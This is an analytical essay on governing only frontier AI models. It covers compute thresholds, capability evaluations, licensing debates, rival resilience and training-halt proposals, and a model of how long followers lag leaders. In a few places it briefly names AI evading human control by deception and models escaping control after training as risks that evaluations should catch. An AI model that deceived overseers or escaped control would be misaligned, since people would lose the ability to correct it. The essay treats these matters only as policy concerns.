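# Governing only frontier AI: keeping a capability lead and getting early warning of new risks

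## What frontier AI governance is and where the idea came from

Frontier AI governance focuses AI regulation on the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that train them. Under this proposal, governments would require those companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the results, and use those results to decide how to guard and release the models. Other AI developers would have few or none of these duties.

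Supporters of frontier AI governance hope for two benefits, a capability lead and early warning of new risks. Responsible developers who stay ahead of criminals and hostile states can use stronger models to defend against weaker ones. And if a dangerous ability appears first in a few closely watched models, society has some time to prepare before it spreads.

Most older rules on AI, by contrast, apply to a use, such as policing or running a power grid, regardless of the model. One example is the Take It Down Act, a US federal law against distributing intimate images without consent. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, praises the law for punishing perpetrators without putting unworkable restrictions on the tool. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), the paper that gave the frontier approach its name and most of its content,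 accepts that such rules are valuable but argues that they miss some of the worst cases. A general-purpose model can reach users nobody foresaw, and some users, such as terrorists, are outside any sector regulator's oversight. A government could instead put the same duties on every model, but that would burden small firms and university groups whose models, by the paper's estimate, add very little to the overall risk.

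### Compute, weights and capabilities

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, computers feed the model text, compare its guess at the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty trillion trillion operations, 10,000 times as many as the earlier GPT-2.

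Regulators care about training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They also care because developers plan it carefully in advance, so it is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists.

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests through a website or programming interface, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Weights that a developer tries to restrict can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

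A model's capabilities are harder to measure than its cost. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a quantitative measure such as the error rate in predicting the next word, from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. Capabilities are what matter for safety, and they may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly as compute grows. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm, through misuse or because people lose control of the model. Examples from Anderljung and colleagues include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

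A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. The evaluator chooses a worrying behaviour and tries hard to draw it out of the model, often by red-teaming, which means playing the part of a malicious user. The result should be compared with what people could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little. A positive result is fairly strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may gain abilities after the test when someone connects it to a search engine, trains it further on specialised data, or finds a better way of asking. For example, researchers found that they could improve a model's answers without changing the model, by telling it to think step by step.

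### Three meanings of "frontier"

Writers on the subject use "frontier" in at least three ways, and often slide between them.

In the capability sense, the frontier is the set of best models at a given time, so models drop out of it as better ones appear. Sexton uses the word this way and counted seven such models in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

In the compute sense, a frontier model is one trained with more than a fixed number of operations. The European Union sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set it at 10^26. A model above a fixed threshold still counts as frontier after better models overtake it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a database of AI models, uses a moving threshold instead. It counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out.

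Anderljung and colleagues use the harm sense, defining a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They say "could" because many of the precautions they want come before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. "General-purpose" excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Researchers once set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues leave such a system out because, in their view, its makers can foresee the harm and more targeted law suits it better.

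In 2023, GPT-4 was a frontier model in the first two senses but probably not in the harm sense. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score, for roughly a year after its release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also lists it as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that no general-purpose model to date appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

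Today GPT-4 counts as frontier only by its training compute, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and only under the European threshold. Its weights have not changed, but the rest of the field has advanced. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on the index in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 further changes of leader, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Training runs on GPT-4's scale have also become routine. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could perform 23 such runs every month by December 2025, whereas the original took 90 to 100 days.

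The capability and harm senses have drawn closer for the newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Sexton notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations to let them patch their systems first.

The differences between the three senses matter because the case for frontier governance relies on all of them. The purpose is to prevent severe harm, the hoped-for warning comes from watching the most capable models, and compute is the quantity a regulator can check before training begins. Unless stated otherwise, "frontier model" below means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time.

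### From data efficiency to frontier regulation

The idea grew out of the question of whether algorithms that learn from less data would help firms catch up with large technology companies that held more of it. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) found that more efficient learning has two effects. It brings a given ability within reach of more people (the access effect), but it also improves what the data-rich companies can build (the performance effect), and those companies may gain more from the improvement.

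The same paper applied the reasoning to misuse. Fake videos would trouble few people if making one took thousands of hours of footage, but a system of the time needed as few as 32 frames. Wider access also helps defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help attackers, but it can also help a company fix those flaws before release. Whether society becomes safer depends on how attack and defence compare in each field and how fast people adopt the defences. Tucker and colleagues did not claim to know the general answer.

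*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023 and shifted the focus from industry to government. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the data paper, was one of its 24 authors. Others worked at universities and policy institutes, and several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposed rules might well bind. The paper lists industry capture of the regulator as a concern, and states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

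The paper bases its case for special treatment on three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly; developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use; and capabilities spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. As examples of unexpected capabilities, the paper cites modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, which had appeared suddenly in larger models. Critics had argued that these jumps were an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that measures giving partial credit show steady progress. Anderljung and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows beforehand which partial-credit measure would have predicted the jump. Their reply is fair, but better measurement might still make the surprises rarer.

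From these difficulties the paper derives three building blocks for regulation:

- a process for writing and updating safety standards, with outside experts, academics and consumer representatives taking part as well as developers;
- visibility for regulators, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- means of securing compliance, from voluntary certification through fines to government licences.

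Licensing is the most contested of these. The paper compares a licence to release a model with the approval that a new drug needs before sale. It also considers a licence to *develop* a model, because thieves can take the weights before release and companies use their models internally long before the public does. The precedent is experimental aircraft, which need a certificate before even a test flight. But the paper describes licensing as potentially excessive for the models of 2023, and reserves it for activities where the evidence points to large-scale harm and milder tools look inadequate.

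Under the standards, developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability (whether it reliably does what its users and developer intend), let outsiders test it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep checking it afterwards, perhaps with a light reassessment every three months. For example, a chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions needs no extra restrictions. An assistant that can help create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them might be released under strict safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. A model that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

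The paper acknowledges uncertainty about which models the rules should cover. Some of its authors would have preferred the capability sense of "frontier", because the harm sense requires judging how dangerous a model is before anyone can say whether the rules apply. As a stopgap, the paper suggests exempting every model trained with less than about 10^26 FLOP. It estimated that a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. GPT-4, trained with a fifth of that compute, would have been exempt. The paper also concedes that the whole scheme depends on frontier models staying expensive. If millions of people could build one, it says, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to protect society against dangerous uses.

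Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) take up that concession, starting from the falling cost of training. Their paper first appeared in 2023, and they presented a shorter version at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It adapts the two effects described by Tucker and colleagues, replacing data with money spent on computing. It also gives the clearest joint statement of the two promised benefits. Companies that spend the most on training keep their advantage as costs fall, and may be able to use it for defence. They are also likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first, which opens what the paper calls a "critical period" before malicious actors obtain the same capabilities. The paper concludes that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", but only if those risks come from the most capable models.

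The three papers come from a small group of researchers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then in Oxford, employed at least one author of each. Pilz and colleagues credit Tucker and colleagues with first introducing many of their ideas, and they cite *Frontier AI Regulation* for the claim that most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in general-purpose models trained with large amounts of compute. Because the papers develop one line of thought, their agreement should not count as three independent findings.

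Governments nevertheless adopted the idea quickly. In September 2024, Belfield described frontier regulation as government policy in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. He defined frontier AI as models that both use record-breaking amounts of compute and could threaten national security. He found the approach attractive because oversight could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, each training such a model once or twice a year. He added that it would be much less useful if better algorithms, or ways of spreading a training run across many sites, allowed smaller developers to build frontier models.

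## The argument for regulating only the frontier, premise by premise

Frontier governance depends on several conditions, including Belfield's condition that small developers remain unable to train frontier models. The full argument has five premises.

1. *The most severe risks come from the most capable general-purpose models.* This is false if small or specialised models can do equally severe harm, or if everyday use of ordinary models does more damage in total than the rare disasters would.
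2. *A few well-funded developers build those models first.* This is false if a cheap training method lets a small group reach a new capability before the leaders do.
3. *Regulators can identify those models and developers before harm occurs.* This is false if neither training compute nor any other early sign picks out the dangerous models.
4. *Watching them gives warning in time to act.* This is false if tests miss the capability, or if it spreads, or a model escapes control, before anyone has prepared.
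5. *Leaving everyone else alone costs little safety and spares much burden.* This is false if exempt models cause severe harm that the same duties would have prevented, or if the duties would have cost the exempt developers little anyway.

The first four premises are reasons to regulate frontier developers, but only the fifth is a reason to regulate no one else, and its defenders qualify it. Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies and also want urgent action on the risks of existing systems. Belfield likewise says he doesn't mean that other forms of AI are unimportant. So "leaving everyone else alone" has to mean sparing other developers the duties to test, report on and secure their models, while laws against fraud or discrimination still apply to everyone.

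### Small models with dangerous skills

The best-known counterexample to the first premise is AlphaFold, a DeepMind model from biology that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein. Pilz and colleagues give its training compute as 10^20 FLOP, three orders of magnitude less than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year. The European compute threshold is 100,000 times AlphaFold's figure, and the Californian threshold is a million times that figure.

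AlphaFold shows that a model can lead its field on very little compute. Predicting a protein's shape is far from causing illness, but Pilz and colleagues worry about related models, such as those that predict how a pathogen interacts with its host. These tools also spread without large budgets. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in November 2020. Two years later, according to Anderljung and colleagues, researchers released OpenFold, which was similarly capable, needed much less training data and ran faster. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would have missed both models.

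Anderljung and colleagues would leave narrow models to targeted law. They expect existing rules to cover anyone who builds a dangerous narrow model on purpose, and they think a court could establish liability more easily in such cases. They call for urgent amendments where the law has gaps.

This works for a developer who sets out to build a dangerous tool. It works less well for their own example, the drug-discovery system, whose makers wanted medicines, not poisons. The makers of a vaccine-design tool would likewise mean well, and the danger would come from a later user. Anderljung and colleagues cite this same difficulty when they ask for special rules on general-purpose models.

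A better defence of the first premise separates two kinds of misuse. The AI company G42's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), distinguishes a model that enables a person with only introductory biology to develop a weapon from one that helps to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.

General-purpose models are the main worry with novices, who need help with everything from buying materials to keeping a culture alive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Specialised design tools matter more for a skilled team that wants to make a biological agent more harmful than those found in nature. Frontier rules can cover the chatbots that novices would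 use, but they will mostly miss these specialised tools.

It is hard to say how much that omission matters, because there is little evidence on specialised tools. G42's framework notes that there is less prior research on evaluating biological design tools and reducing their risks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against treating every new ability as a workable weapon, and raises the question of what an openly released model adds to published gene sequences and ordinary search tools. Its near-term priorities are AI help in evading the screening of dangerous sequences, the assembly of such sequences from fragments on benchtop synthesisers, and automated laboratories that carry out narrow protocols. A regulator could address much of that list through rules for laboratory equipment and suppliers that don't depend on model size. The review adds that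 the same models speed up the design of vaccines and antitoxins, so suppressing them indiscriminately would also remove some protection.

Pilz and colleagues, like Anderljung's group, expect most of the dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. That may well be right, but biology could be the exception. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that *many* of the most severe risks come from the most capable general models. Biological design tools need rules of their own, however much compute went into them.

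### Ordinary models in wide use

The first premise also depends on what "severe" means. Defenders of frontier governance mean the worst single events, such as an engineered pandemic. A critic can instead add up smaller harms. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Bengio and colleagues call these harms well documented but find little systematic data on how common or serious they are, so nobody can yet compare their total with the expected harm from a rare catastrophe.

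Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the smaller harms deserve more of the attention. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that if AI develops as earlier technologies did, entrenched discrimination, lost jobs, mass surveillance and a weakened press matter far more than the catastrophic scenarios.

Defenders of the frontier approach reply that other laws deal with these harms. Bengio and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias, privacy and copyright, while the 2026 edition keeps to risks that arise at the frontier and leaves the rest to bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. In law, this division is safe only if the other rules exist and work, which they often do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that most high-risk sectors already have heavy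 regulation that applies whether or not anyone uses AI. For example, a lender who illegally rejects applicants because of their race breaks the same law whether the lender uses a neural network or a paper form.

Fake intimate images are a harder test. Suppose a student uses an image generator to turn a classmate's photograph into a realistic nude. Frontier rules would contribute almost nothing, because the generator need not be near the frontier and a dangerous-capability test would only confirm an ability that is already well known.

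Making the model behave better would not help much either. In an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model cannot detect whether the person in the picture consented, so its developer can prevent the abuse only by making it refuse all nudity. Many developers do this, and with a closed model they can try to enforce it. With an open-weight model, users can train the refusal away. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore judged that open models add substantially to this risk, but they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low.

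The Take It Down Act applies to the person who shares the picture, whichever model produced it. To that extent the defenders are right, because a law on use deals with this harm better than any frontier rule could. But such a law applies only after someone has shared the image, and punishing the culprit requires finding him. It also does not regulate the maker of the tool, a feature the Third Way memo praised.

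If lawmakers want the makers of image generators to take precautions, they will have to regulate small models based on what those models do. The case for this is strongest for images of child sexual abuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider wrong regardless of how they are used, and which they want models to refuse to make. The fifth premise therefore fails, though on a limited point. Leaving the developers of ordinary image models entirely unregulated allows harm that a narrow duty could reduce, without requiring every small firm to do the full testing expected of frontier developers.

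### What the exemption saves

The best official figure on the burden is the number of companies that a proposed US reporting rule would have covered. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule, which concerned large models and computing clusters, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau projected that it would apply to no more than 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. Each company would have emailed the government a notification every quarter.

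Belfield argues that compliance would cost such firms only a small fraction of what they spend on development. He says they already assess risks when they plan a training run, so sharing the assessment with a government adds little. This is plausible. If a run costs $100 million in compute and compliance costs $1 million, the rule adds one per cent. The same $1 million might exceed a university group's whole budget, and the exemption spares such groups that burden.

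The estimate is less reassuring about stricter rules. Belfield's plan begins with notification but could later include approval before training, inspections of data centres and a regulator's permission before release. These requirements would burden developers mainly by delaying them. A developer typically holds first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, so a two-month wait for approval could use up its whole time in the lead.

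The rules would also burden some people they exempt. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objects on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. Few such projects could afford a training run above the threshold, but many rely on weights that larger companies publish. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models, but they want frontier developers to hold back potentially dangerous models until they can show that release is safe. Researchers and small firms would then lose some of the benefit of open release.

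Critics also fear that the rules would entrench the companies they bind. An exemption for small developers helps challengers while they stay small, because only the incumbents pay for tests and reports. But a challenger that grows past the threshold takes on costs that the incumbents can spread over far more revenue, and under a licensing system it needs a permission that they already have.

Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could concentrate power. They propose pairing licensing with authority to stop abuses of market dominance and with public support for wide access to low-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that concentration also weakens security. If many applications depend on the same few models, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best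 models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research requires.

The entrenchment objection counts heavily against licences and restrictions on release, but very little against a quarterly email, which will not keep anyone out of the market. It is therefore a reason to prefer light duties at the frontier rather than to reject frontier rules in general.

### What the exemption costs

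The other half of the fifth premise is that exempt models do little harm that the rules could have prevented. Omaar doubts this too, since a compute threshold may miss high-performing models. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that it may, because good data and new algorithms can make up for a smaller training run.

Weaker models can also cause harm through volume. Running a trained model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. A mediocre model that writes a million personalised scam messages may do more harm than a highly capable one that a few researchers use. But testing the mediocre model for dangerous capabilities wouldn't help much, because writing any one of those messages takes no unusual capability. Exempting weaker models therefore loses less safety in this case than it first appears to, since the duties it waives are poorly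 suited to the harm.

The more serious problem is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce it by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, after just over two years at the slowest of those rates, or about seven months at the fastest. Their models would then be exempt, though the capability would be just as dangerous.

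Anderljung and colleagues foresee this and offer a partial solution. Once regulators know that a capability is dangerous, they can identify the training runs likely to produce it and extend the rules to them, even though the resulting models are no longer state of the art. But the number of regulated developers would then grow as costs fell, and the rules would no longer be narrow, which was what made them attractive. The fifth premise is therefore most plausible when a capability is new, and becomes less so each year after.

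### The case for resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor have a deeper objection to the frontier approach. They think it puts the main defence in the wrong place, because whether an ability is harmful depends on context that the model usually lacks. In a phishing attack, for example, a criminal sends a deceptive email to get into a company's systems. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks a target, has a model write a convincing message and then exploits the compromised account. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from this attacker or from a marketing department. The model would help the criminal if it accepted such requests, but refusing them all would make it useless for ordinary work.

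The same goes for propaganda. *AI safety is not a model property* cites research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore be effective using a model that never writes anything false. He could have it summarise real news accurately, then add the misleading context himself.

Their second argument is against nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences to build it and bans on open-weight models. The techniques are widely known and the costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. One leak or one cheaper training method could also defeat such a policy.

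In a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and that AI has no such bottleneck. They put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most.

They would instead invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Against phishing, that means better email filters and browsers that block malicious websites. Against cyberattacks more widely, they want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also favour early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and, more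 cautiously, releasing open models so that defenders everywhere have good tools.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied to the earlier essay. He grants that many safeguards belong outside the model but argues that some belong inside it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right, and the phishing example suggests why. It depends on an attacker who breaks the job into innocent-looking pieces and keeps the plan to himself. If he hands the whole job to a single model, the developer can see what the pieces add up to. *AI safety is not a model property* says that reviewing an account's past requests for signs of abuse is far easier than building safety into the model, and counts this as a possible advantage of closed models.

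Narayanan and Kapoor also accept more of the frontier argument than their slogan suggests. They want red-teaming to give early warning of what the best models enable attackers to do. They want outsiders to lead it because a developer has little reason to discover that its product is useful for hacking. In their 2026 reply, they concede that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. But they reject the step from monitoring frontier developers to licensing them.

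They admit that their plan has a weakness. Resilience requires a government to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and they consider the American federal government bad at all three. A country that chooses resilience over controls on models, and then fails to build it, ends up with neither.

### The case for stopping earlier

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects from the opposite side. Most frontier proposals let a company train a model, test it, then decide what to do with it. Barnett thinks waiting until after training is too late for what he calls catastrophically dangerous models. These include models that could cause large-scale harm directly and models that could automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor.

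He starts from how easily people can copy and run a finished model. Developers spread many copies of the weights across different chips during training and save more along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Training may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few. A government therefore has a small number of enormous sites to watch before training, but afterwards it would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

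Barnett therefore describes a regime that would prevent the training. Governments would ban all training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes training easier to split across many sites. Rival states would verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

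For now, he wants governments only to preserve the option of imposing this. They would fit chips with location tracking, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. Resident inspectors, modeled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are another possibility.

This plan shares the first three premises of the frontier argument because it also focuses on danger from the largest training runs. It departs from the fourth because a warning that arrives after training may come too late if the model can escape control. It departs from the fifth because restrictions on research and on clusters of chips would affect many people who never train a frontier model. Enforcement might involve regular interviews with researchers about their work. Restrictions this broad make sense only if the danger is real. Barnett's paper mostly treats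 the danger as a possibility and examines what governments could still do if they came to believe in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convinced of the risk of catastrophic loss of control. They call it speculative, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is above zero. They expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones, and they would rely on the same downstream defences as they do against misuse.

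Both sides expect cheaper training to make restrictions harder to enforce and more intrusive. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't rely on restrictions, while Barnett concludes that they may have to restrict the research that makes training cheaper, and prepare to do so soon. The choice between them depends largely on whether there could be a model that no filter, patch or screening system would contain. If so, downstream defences are not enough. Otherwise, Barnett's regime would impose an enormous burden for very little benefit.

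However, they agree with Anderljung and colleagues on one modest measure, making developers disclose more about their models and protecting employees who report problems. In their 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the points both camps agree on, and complain that they have yet to see concrete federal action on them.

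## Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues use a small mathematical model to argue that falling training costs help the leading developers too. This is their reply to the concern that cheaper training threatens the second premise, that a few well-funded developers reach new capabilities first.

### From dollars to performance

The model turns money into performance in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on computing, and the price-performance of the hardware, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys:

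b = f_h(i)

Here b is training compute. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then determines how much performance, p, the developer gets out of those operations:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Pilz and colleagues write this combined function as f_c(i) and call it compute efficiency.

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The chips used for machine learning have doubled in operations per dollar about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy about every nine months. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company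 Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The combined effect of better chips and algorithms works out at a nearly fourfold fall in cost each year in the first example and just over threefold in the second.

The access and performance effects both follow from the rise in f_c. On a graph with spending on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, an efficiency gain shifts the whole curve. The access effect is how far the curve moves left (the same performance for less money), and the performance effect is how far it moves up (more performance for the same money). Because both measure the same shift, an efficiency gain that produces the access effect also produces the performance effect wherever extra compute still improves performance.

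### Three developers and two capabilities

Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of developer. A leader spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a large company adding AI to its products, spends a good deal but isn't trying to advance the frontier. The third is an individual or a small research group with very little money. They assume that a capability, X, appears in any model whose performance passes a certain level.

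At first nobody can train a model with capability X. As efficiency improves, the leader can do so first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. But by then the leader has used the same improvements to get well past X, perhaps to a harder capability, Y, that neither of the others can reach. By the time Y spreads to them, the leader will have advanced further.

The set-up almost directly implies that the leader comes first, since all three developers face the same curve at any given moment and more spending buys more performance. We can't tell from the curve alone how long the others will take to catch up, or whether the gap matters.

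Pilz and colleagues also state three simplifying assumptions, which they later relax: each developer's spending stays constant, everyone has equal access to improvements in chips and algorithms, and everyone uses only models they have trained themselves.

### How long followers take

Pilz and colleagues do not estimate the delay. The calculation that follows is not theirs, but it needs only one addition to their model. Suppose that efficiency multiplies the value of every dollar by the same factor, g, each year. If g is 4, then $25 million will buy next year what $100 million buys today. A follower who spends 1/R of the leader's budget can match the leader's present performance once efficiency has grown R-fold. The lag, T, in years is therefore the solution of g^T = R:

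T = ln R / ln g

The formula does not include the date, so a constant R gives a constant lag. The follower stays T years behind for as long as both keep spending at the same rates, even though both are improving. The lag is also the same whether the performance curve is steep or nearly flat, because the follower climbs the same curve that the leader climbed.

The table assumes that the price-performance of chips doubles every two years, which is a 1.41-fold increase each year. The four rates of algorithmic progress come from the estimates discussed below.

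| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Follower spends 1/10 | Follower spends 1/100 | Follower spends 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 19 months | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 9 months | 18 months | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 12 months | 1.6 years |

If the leader spends $100 million on a training run, the first column describes a company with $10 million and the last a group with $100,000. The group has a hundredth of the company's budget but waits only three times as long. To double its lead over the company, the leader would therefore have to spend ten times as much.

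In practice, leaders have raised their spending over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the largest investors double their spending on training about every two years, and that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3. If only the leader raises its spending, the ratio of its budget to the follower's (R) grows, and so does the lag. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a follower who starts with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 19 months for a capability that the leader reaches today, but 31 months for one that the leader reaches in four years. If the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's, R stays at 10 and the lag falls to about 15 months, because the follower gains from a rising budget as well as from rising efficiency. A general boom in AI spending therefore shortens the lag. The lag lengthens only if leaders' spending grows faster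 than everyone else's, and Pilz and colleagues point out that nobody can keep raising spending exponentially.

Equal access to improvements is also doubtful. Large developers hire many of the best researchers, so they find many of the better algorithms first, and they increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost outside customers. If an algorithm takes six months to leak, usually because employees change jobs, then a follower works with the efficiency of six months ago, which adds six months to the lag in the formula. Pilz and colleagues add that this advantage could compound if models become good enough to do AI research, since the leader could use the best ones to improve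 its own algorithms.

Relaxing the third simplification shrinks the lead. People can rent access to models they could never train, download the weights of other models, or train on a stronger model's outputs, and spies may steal weights. Anyone who can download the leader's model has no lag, regardless of either side's budget. The table applies only to capabilities that followers have to rebuild themselves.

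### How fast algorithms improve

The rows of the table differ by a factor of about three, so the speed of algorithmic progress matters a good deal, but nobody knows it at all precisely.

The usual low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or some 22,000-fold in all. The paper fitted a statistical relationship between a model's size, training data, date and prediction error. Its data covered 103 models with the transformer design, which nearly all current language models use, and 127 older ones. The estimate covers the first and largest stage of training, on general text, but not later stages such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

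It also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is false. Companies with more compute may also have better algorithms, and a statistical model can then attribute gains to the passage of time when they came from spending. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated. The same article gives the threefold estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

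A later estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measures capability rather than prediction error. They placed models evaluated on different benchmarks on a single capability scale, then treated each model's capability as the sum of two parts, one that grows with the logarithm of training compute and one that reflects the quality of its algorithms. Growth in the second part is algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about sixfold a year, with an interval from twofold to fiftyfold. To separate the two parts, they estimated the contribution of compute from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama.

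The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of ten tests, the author fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each line was about 60-fold.

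The individual slopes range from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, which is reason for caution. The range is this wide partly because the method starts each line from the first model to reach a score, even if that model used compute wastefully. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, and a week is too short for better algorithms to explain a difference that large.

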